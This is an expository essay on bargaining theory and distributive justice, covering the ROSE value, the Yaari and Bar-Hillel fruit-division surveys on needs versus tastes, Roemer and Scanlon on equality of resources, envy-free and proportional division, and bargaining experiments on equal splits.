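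The same idea explains why the second machine changes the outcome and the threat to smash B's tool does not. When A and B share the 60 hours, the ROSE outcome is halfway between two outcomes, one where A gets the most that B would accept giving it and one where B gets the most that A would accept giving it. Without any fallbacks, A could demand 360 and B could demand 180, so the outcome is (180, 90). The threat to B's tool leaves these demands unchanged. With the second machine, A would reject any deal that gives B more than 120, so the outcome moves to (240, 60), as it does under the Nash rule, and A keeps the benefit of its alternative whether or not it deserves it.

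Resistance to threats has a drawback. In the table, B's help raises A's payoff by 50, but B gets no more than it could have had by ignoring A. Similarly, if a baker has already baked a loaf and can only give it to a customer or throw it away, the baker's best alternative is worth nothing. The baker therefore gets next to nothing for the loaf, even if the ingredients cost a dollar. The two could agree on a price before the baking starts, but people can't always agree in advance.

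The ROSE value also violates the principle that more options never hurt an agent. Diffractor considers this necessary, because the CoCo value follows from that principle together with a few milder ones. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, since a sensible opponent will swerve. If the car had a steering wheel, the opponent could insist that this driver swerve some of the time.

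The ROSE value neutralises threats that lower the other agent's payoff by the same amount whatever that agent does. An agent can still profit from a conditional threat, which lowers the other's payoff from every option except the one the threatener wants. The threatener's gain is limited by how much it benefits from that option, and no longer grows with the harm it could do. If the agents can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, and the agents would have to bargain again over which one to choose.

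## Needs, tastes and claims that utilities do not show

How A got its second machine can affect whether A deserves extra hours for it, but a bargaining problem doesn't include that history. It also leaves out why an hour is worth 6 to A and only 2 to C. C might be ill, or might just not care much about the work. Many arbitrators would want to know which, although the utilities are the same in both cases.

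Welfarism is the view that only the agents' utility levels matter in judging an outcome. It implies that the reasons for those levels, such as needs or tastes, make no difference. Experiments from around 1980 suggest that many people disagree.

### The same fruit as needs and as tastes

Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith "if the division is to be just". In the first version, doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of vitamin F from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, the more the better, and they can't trade afterwards.

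If Jones gets *g* grapefruit and Smith gets all the other fruit, Jones absorbs 100*g* milligrams and Smith absorbs 50(24 − *g*). Both men absorb 800 milligrams when *g* is 8. The total is largest when *g* is 12.

In two further versions, Smith absorbs only 20 or 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. The table shows how many grapefruit Jones gets under each rule. Smith gets the remaining grapefruit and all the avocados.

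| Rule | Smith absorbs 50 mg | 20 mg | 9.1 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, maximin | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Equal-fractions | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nash | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Utilitarian | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Nash or equal-fractions, starting from an equal split of the fruit | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Nash or equal-fractions, after Smith has received the avocados | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Only the egalitarian rule and maximin give Smith more fruit as his condition gets worse.

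The same numbers can also describe tastes. In this version, Jones likes grapefruit and will buy any number of them at prices up to a dollar a pound, but he detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In a variant, he will pay only up to 20 cents. Both men are in the same tax bracket.

Most of the respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, typically 18 to 23 years old, who answered one of these questions at the end of their entrance examination. They had five minutes to choose one of five listed divisions. The table gives the percentage who chose each division, with a dash where a question didn't list that division.

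| Grapefruit for Jones | Needs, 50 mg | Needs, 20 mg | Needs, 9.1 mg | Tastes, 50 cents | Tastes, 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, and half the avocados | 8 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | – | – | 38 | – | – |
| 4 | – | 82 | – | – | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 82 | 7 | 6 | 28 | 28 |
| 9 | 8 | – | – | 24 | – |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 146 | 52 | 122 | 102 |

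When Smith absorbed only 20 milligrams from each fruit, 82% of respondents gave him enough extra grapefruit to keep the two men equal. When the same numbers described the men's tastes, only 6% did, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. Respondents tended to compensate Smith for needing more fruit, but not for enjoying it less.

Their support for compensation had limits. When Smith absorbed 9.1 milligrams per fruit, 38% still chose the division that let both men absorb equal amounts, but the other 62% chose divisions that gave Jones more. The equal division now gave each man only about 200 milligrams. Raising Jones's share from 2 grapefruit to 6 would give him another 400 milligrams, while Smith would lose about 36.

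A rule that uses only the numbers has to divide the fruit the same way whether they describe needs or tastes. It may match people's answers in one case, but not in both.

A welfarist can reply that neither milligrams of vitamin nor dollars are utilities. If each extra milligram does less good than the last, even a utilitarian has a reason to divide the vitamin more evenly than if milligrams were utilities. This can explain some of the difference, but it is hard to explain all of it this way. Suppose the benefit levelled off so quickly that the best division minimised the sum of 1 divided by each man's milligrams. In the 20-milligram version, Jones would still get about 7.4 grapefruit, well above the 4 that most respondents gave him. A welfarist who replies this way also accepts that an arbitrator has to know what the numbers describe before converting them into utilities.

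Yaari and Bar-Hillel also compared two problems about needs. In the new problem, each grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F and each avocado contains 100 milligrams of vitamin G. Jones needs vitamin F, but his body uses up half a milligram of G to process each milligram of F. Smith needs only G. The men can reach the same combinations of useful vitamin as in the 50-milligram version, including 800 milligrams each. But 37% of 110 respondents chose 800 each, compared with 82% in the earlier version. Another 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, which 2% had chosen earlier.

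The change may be partly due to how the shares look. Jones can now get his 1,200 milligrams from all the grapefruit, which Smith can't use, and half the avocados. That seems more even-handed than giving him every grapefruit when Smith could use some. Respondents may also have doubted that 800 milligrams of one vitamin is worth the same as 800 of another. The list of answers mistakenly omitted one of the original five combinations, though only 8% had chosen it in the first problem.

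### When Jones and Smith believe different things

In another version, nobody knows how much vitamin the fruits contain. Jones believes that a grapefruit has 100 milligrams and an avocado none, while Smith believes that each has 50. Both men absorb the vitamin equally well.

Of 145 respondents, 34% gave each man six of each fruit. Fewer than 10% had chosen this division in the corresponding problems about needs and tastes. The equal split is inefficient in the men's own judgment, since both would prefer a division in which Jones has 9 grapefruit and Smith has 3 grapefruit and all the avocados. Another 51% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest of the fruit, so that each man believes he is getting 800 milligrams. The remaining 15% gave Jones 6, 9 or 12 grapefruit and Smith the rest.

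The argument for the equal split is that a fruit contains the same amount of vitamin whoever eats it, so six of each fruit gives both men the same amount, whatever that amount is. If Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith gets the rest, and Jones's beliefs are correct, Jones absorbs 800 milligrams and Smith 400. If Smith is right, the amounts are reversed. The total is the same under every division, so the equal split doesn't waste any vitamin.

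But an arbitrator would have to stop the men from making a trade they both want. Yaari and Bar-Hillel suggest that moral agents might refuse the trade themselves. Jones thinks moving to 9 grapefruit would cut Smith's vitamin from 600 milligrams to 300, and Smith thinks it would cut Jones's from 600 to 450, so each would think he was harming the other. However, it is paternalistic for Jones to protect Smith from a trade because he thinks Smith's beliefs are foolish.

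A problem about an inheritance avoids this difficulty. Laban must divide an estate of 1,000 dollars between two brothers who don't speak to each other. Reuben is sure that it is worth 1,200 dollars, and Simeon is sure that it is worth 800. If Laban gives Reuben 600 and Simeon 400, each will think he has received exactly half. Of 62 respondents, 48% chose this division and 52% chose 500 each. Both divisions are efficient, so a respondent could ignore the brothers' beliefs without blocking a trade.

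An equal split seems better here because Simeon would have a legitimate complaint if he learned the truth. The case for following people's beliefs is stronger when they have good evidence or when the decision mainly concerns their own lives.

### Are survey answers evidence about justice?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel thought we should test a theory of justice against people's moral judgments, as we test other theories against evidence. They borrowed from Rawls the idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and judgments until further changes would do more harm than good. At that point we may keep a principle and give up a judgment that conflicts with it. They thought the study of justice was still far from that point.

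On most questions, economists and graduate students who came to lectures on the subject answered much as the applicants did. A group of 44 economists and students had several weeks to consider the problem about beliefs, and more than half still chose equal amounts of believed vitamin. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, though it doesn't show that they were right.

A more serious limitation is that each applicant answered only one question, so nobody had to compare needs with tastes and explain why they should lead to different divisions. Some applicants might have revised their answers after seeing both versions, and reflective equilibrium depends on such revisions. Because the question was part of an examination, applicants may also have treated it as a puzzle with a clever solution.

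According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, it is debatable how much theorists can learn from such surveys. They can at least show that a distinction matters to people who have no theory to defend. Whether it should matter depends on the reasons for it, and there are good reasons to distinguish needs from tastes. Illness can prevent someone from pursuing almost any plan, while someone who doesn't much like grapefruit can eat something else.

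The distinction between needs and tastes is hard to apply. Yaari and Bar-Hillel cite Dworkin's sculptor, whose art requires very expensive materials. This could count as a need or a taste, or as part of what makes the sculptor productive. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) reports further surveys with the same pattern. Respondents gave larger shares to people who got less out of the goods when needs were at stake, and to people who got more out of them when enjoyment was. But real problems don't specify which is at stake, so it is hard to predict what people will consider just.

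### Roemer's argument and Scanlon's reply

In *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986), Roemer argued that bargaining theory discards information that justice requires. Once we turn a division of goods into a list of utilities, we can no longer tell who has what, or whether the goods are medicines or luxuries. Roemer concluded that principles of justice must consider what the goods are, which he called their "names".

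The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the loss of information with an indivisible prize. The Nash and equal-fractions rules both recommend a fifty-fifty lottery, even if the prize is worth one dollar to one party and ten to the other. This example is an objection only to scale-invariant rules, since the egalitarian rule would give the first party a ten-in-eleven chance of winning. Roemer's objection applies to the egalitarian rule too, because it requires equal gains regardless of what they consist of.

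One alternative is to equalise resources instead of utilities. People would get equal shares of goods and opportunities, and any differences in how much they then enjoyed their lives would not be a matter of justice. In *Equality of Resources Implies Equality of Welfare*, Roemer (1986) listed conditions that he argued any method of equalising resources should meet, and proved that the only method that meets them all is the one that makes everyone's utility equal.

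His argument begins with Andrea and Bob, who share some corn. Bob gets less utility from corn because his body has fewer endorphins. An egalitarian about resources may not object to Bob's lower utility in itself, but endorphins are a resource too, and if we count them, Bob has a claim to extra corn. In the machine example, we could also trace C's 2 per hour to poor eyesight or a lack of training. If we count everything that affects utility as a resource, C should get extra hours until the gains are equal, which leads back to the 10-20-30 split.

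Roemer expressed this idea in a condition called consistency of resource allocation across dimensions. Suppose one society distributes corn and endorphins, another distributes only corn, and once the first has distributed its endorphins, any division of the corn would produce the same utilities in both. The condition requires the two societies to divide their corn in the same way. Other conditions require that the allocation be efficient and that nobody's utility fall when the total supply of goods grows. The result resembles Kalai's derivation of equal gains, which also relied on a condition that new options hurt nobody.

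Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, replied that several of these conditions assume welfarism. An egalitarian about resources would require that growth not shrink anyone's share of goods. Roemer's condition is about utility instead, so someone who rejects utility as the measure of a fair share has no reason to accept it.

Scanlon also thought that the consistency condition covers far too much. It was meant for hidden resources such as endorphins. But Roemer's framework doesn't identify the goods, so the condition also applies to societies that distribute entirely different goods but have the same pattern of utilities. The natural reason to treat those societies alike is that only utility matters, and equality of resources rejects that view.

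This reply weakens the theorem considerably, but does not solve the problem of Andrea and Bob. Someone who would compensate a blind person but not a person with low spirits needs a reason for treating them differently. Scanlon proposed that a list of resources should reflect interests, such as food, shelter and education, that people share despite their different preferences. People can argue about what belongs on the list, but only by naming particular interests. A strong preference for something is not, by itself, much of an argument for adding it.

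Roemer and Scanlon agreed that justice requires information about goods that utilities leave out. Roemer took his theorem as further evidence that a theory without the names of goods is inadequate, not as showing that we should equalise welfare.

### Envy and proportional shares

Two tests from the theory of fair division compare the agents' shares instead of their utilities. One is freedom from envy. If the agents use all 60 hours, only a 20-20-20 split passes this test. The other is proportionality, which requires each of the *n* agents to value its own share at 1/*n* of the whole or more.

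In the machine example, all 60 hours would be worth 360 to A, so A's proportional share must be worth at least 120, which takes 20 hours. B and C likewise need 20 hours each, so 20-20-20 is also the only proportional division. The equal-gains split, 10-20-30, fails both tests.

When the value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts, an envy-free division of everything is proportional. Each agent values its own share at least as highly as any other, and so at least as highly as the average share, which is worth 1/*n* of the whole. With three agents, a proportional division can still cause envy. Suppose the machine is free on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, worth 4, 6 and 0 to A. If A gets Monday, it has 40% of the total value, more than a third, but it would rather have Tuesday.

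Neither test needs a common scale of utility. When there are several goods, people can reach an efficient and envy-free division by starting with equal budgets and trading at market prices. Jones and Smith could start with six of each fruit and swap avocados for grapefruit one for one, which leaves Jones with all the grapefruit and Smith with all the avocados.

The tests match the survey answers about tastes much better than those about needs. In the 20-milligram version, 82% of respondents gave Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith everything else. This division fails both tests, because Jones would rather have Smith's share and gets only a third of the vitamin he could absorb from all the fruit. When the same numbers described tastes, 94% chose a division that passes both.

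This makes sense because the tests don't depend on how much Smith gets out of a fruit. That seems right if Smith just isn't fond of fruit, but wrong if he has a medical condition. To take the condition into account, we could treat a person's body as part of their share. Smith would then envy Jones's metabolism, and extra fruit could compensate him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two conflicting principles. The compensation principle requires that people with the same preferences end up equally well off, even if their abilities differ. The reward principle requires that people with the same abilities not envy each other, even if their preferences differ. An outcome that passes a full envy test satisfies both. When people with unequal skills work to produce what they consume, there may be no efficient outcome that satisfies both, for example if the most skilled people strongly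 dislike working.

A transfer can also remove envy without making anyone better off. In the problem with two vitamins, suppose Jones has 4 grapefruit and 2 avocados and Smith has the rest. Jones gets 400 useful milligrams and would get 800 from Smith's share, so he envies Smith. If Smith now gives Jones his 8 grapefruit, which are useless to Smith, Jones can't use them either because he lacks the avocados to process them. Both men get as much vitamin as before, but Jones no longer envies Smith, because Smith's avocados would do nothing for him without grapefruit. This hardly seems to make the division fair. Proportionality is a better test here, since Jones still gets only a third of what he could get from all the fruit.

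### Expensive tastes, effort and promises

Suppose an hour was once worth 3 to C, as it is to B. The egalitarian rule then gave A, B and C 12, 24 and 24 hours, and each gained 72. C has since trained itself to be satisfied only by very elaborate work, so an hour is now worth 2 to it. The rule now gives them 10, 20 and 30 hours, which is six more for C but lowers everyone's gain to 60. A and B can fairly ask why they should lose hours because C raised its own standards.

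Arneson (1989), in *Equality and equal opportunity for welfare*, argued that people should have equal opportunities for welfare instead of equal welfare. Under this view, people who end up worse off because they were negligent, took voluntary risks or cultivated expensive tastes have no claim to compensation, but people with disabilities do. Arneson also rejected equality of resources, partly because it ignores how well people can turn goods into a satisfying life. If talents count as resources to be shared, talented people owe others for abilities they may not want to use, which he called the "slavery of the talented".

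Choice may not be the right dividing line, though. Scanlon considers people whose religion makes them feel guilty or imposes heavy burdens. Most of them grew up with their religion and never chose it, but it would be odd for them to demand compensation for it as bad luck. They hold their beliefs because they think them true. Scanlon thinks justice should protect everyone's opportunity to practise a religion and leave them responsible for how happy it makes them. This seems right for convictions a person endorses, but less convincing for a craving the person would gladly be rid of.

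One compromise is to give weight to both resources and welfare. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2005), in *Impartiality, priority, and solidarity in the theory of justice*, derive rules that equalise an index of the two. If the index is an agent's hours multiplied by its gain, A gets about 14.5 hours in the machine example, B 20.5 and C 25, roughly halfway between equal hours and equal gains. Alpha-fairness gives the same division when α is 2. An arbitrator who is unsure how far C is responsible for its low utility could find this compromise reasonable, but would still have to choose the index.

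Effort is another common reason for unequal shares. Suppose the machine was broken and the agents repaired it, with A working for 10 hours, C for 20 and B not at all. If machine time should be proportional to effort, the split is 20-0-40. If A and C fixed equally many faults and machine time should be proportional to contribution, the split is 30-0-30. Bar-Hillel begins with a general rule that the ratio of two people's rewards should equal the ratio of whatever quality makes one rank above the other. The surveys provided no simple way to identify this quality. A person's effort may also depend on luck, for example if B was ill during the repairs.

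Prior claims raise a similar question. Suppose the machine's owner promised C 15 hours before the agents met. An arbitrator could set those hours aside and divide the other 45 equally, which gives 15-15-30, or treat the promise as a guaranteed minimum, which 20-20-20 already satisfies. The right choice depends on what the promise was for. If the 15 hours were payment for work, C has earned them in addition to an equal share. If the owner only meant to ensure that C wouldn't be left out, C has no claim to more than 20. Neither the disagreement point nor the feasible set contains this information, because in both cases C can't use the machine without the others' consent.

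### What bargainers actually divide

Unlike surveys in which respondents judge other people's shares, bargaining experiments show what people agree to when their own money is at stake. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) had 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, bargain in anonymous pairs. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could exchange offers and messages freely. Participants earned one euro cent or one yen for each egg, and they could see how many eggs the other person's hens would lay.

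When every hen laid one egg, about 90% of pairs divided the 150 hens equally. In another round, one person's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one. If people bargained over the number of hens, or followed any scale-invariant and symmetric rule, they would still have taken 75 each. Instead, the most common agreement gave 50 hens to the person whose hens laid two eggs and 100 to the other, so that both got 100 eggs.

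Across all rounds, a person received about 16 fewer hens for each extra egg their own hens laid, and about 20 more for each extra egg the other person's hens laid, counting eggs per hen. Equalizing earnings exactly would usually have required a change of 25 hens. People therefore went most of the way towards equal earnings, which fits the egalitarian rule much better than the Nash or equal-fractions rule.

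Participants equalised total earnings more than gains over the fallback. In one round, one participant's fallback if they reached no agreement was 90 hens that laid two eggs each, worth 180, while the other's was worth 30. The most common agreement gave each of them 100, which left the stronger person 80 below their fallback. About 52% of the agreements in that round left someone with less than their fallback, which bargaining theory usually assumes can't happen. Equal earnings were rare when they would have left someone at least 62% below their fallback.

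Navarro and Veszteg found that the agreements were closest on average to a rule called deal-me-out. The rule divides the money equally unless one person would get more by leaving. That person then gets exactly what they would have gotten by leaving, and the other person gets the rest.

These results don't strictly refute scale invariance, because the test assumes that people care only about their own money. If I dislike earning more than you, better hens change my preferences over how to divide them, and scale invariance doesn't determine how the agreement should change. But the experiment does show that treating people's earnings as their utilities and applying the Nash rule gives poor predictions.

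Earlier experiments, including Roth and Malouf's *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), suggested that how strongly bargainers are drawn to equal earnings depends on what they know about each other's payoffs, as Navarro and Veszteg note. In *On welfarism and scale invariance* (2025), Navarro and Veszteg varied both the payoffs and this information. When bargainers knew only their own payoffs, rescaling one person's payoffs did not affect the agreements. When they knew both people's payoffs, changing the units affected the agreements, but moving only the end points of the scale generally did not. This is expected if people want equal earnings, because they can't equalise payoffs they don't know.

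The researchers describe the second finding as support for welfarism, but their test is much narrower than the comparison of needs with tastes. The farmers were all earning money, and nobody needed eggs for medical reasons. Someone who splits earnings equally in a laboratory may still think a sick person should get more.

Preferring equal earnings can also be wasteful. If participants could transfer money after dividing the hens, the person with the better hens should take all 150, earn 300 and pay half of that to the other person. Each would then get 150 instead of 100. But Navarro and Veszteg, in *How robust is the equal split*, found that equal splits remained common between two people even when payments were possible and the pair could have earned more. They attribute this mainly to people's limited ability to work out better deals.

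The hen farmers got their fallbacks by chance, which may be why the stronger ones gave up so much. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, made participants earn their fallbacks. Participants still used a strong position less than theory predicts, so the chance assignment can't be the whole explanation.

Respect for earlier claims also seems to depend on who has the power to insist on it. Gantner and Oexl (2023), in *Respecting entitlements in legislative bargaining*, studied groups whose members had prior entitlements to the money, with either a majority or a single person deciding. More than a third of experienced proposers offered at most 10% of the surplus to members whose consent they didn't need. Members keep their entitlements even when a proposer can ignore them, so these offers are poor evidence of what the members were owed.
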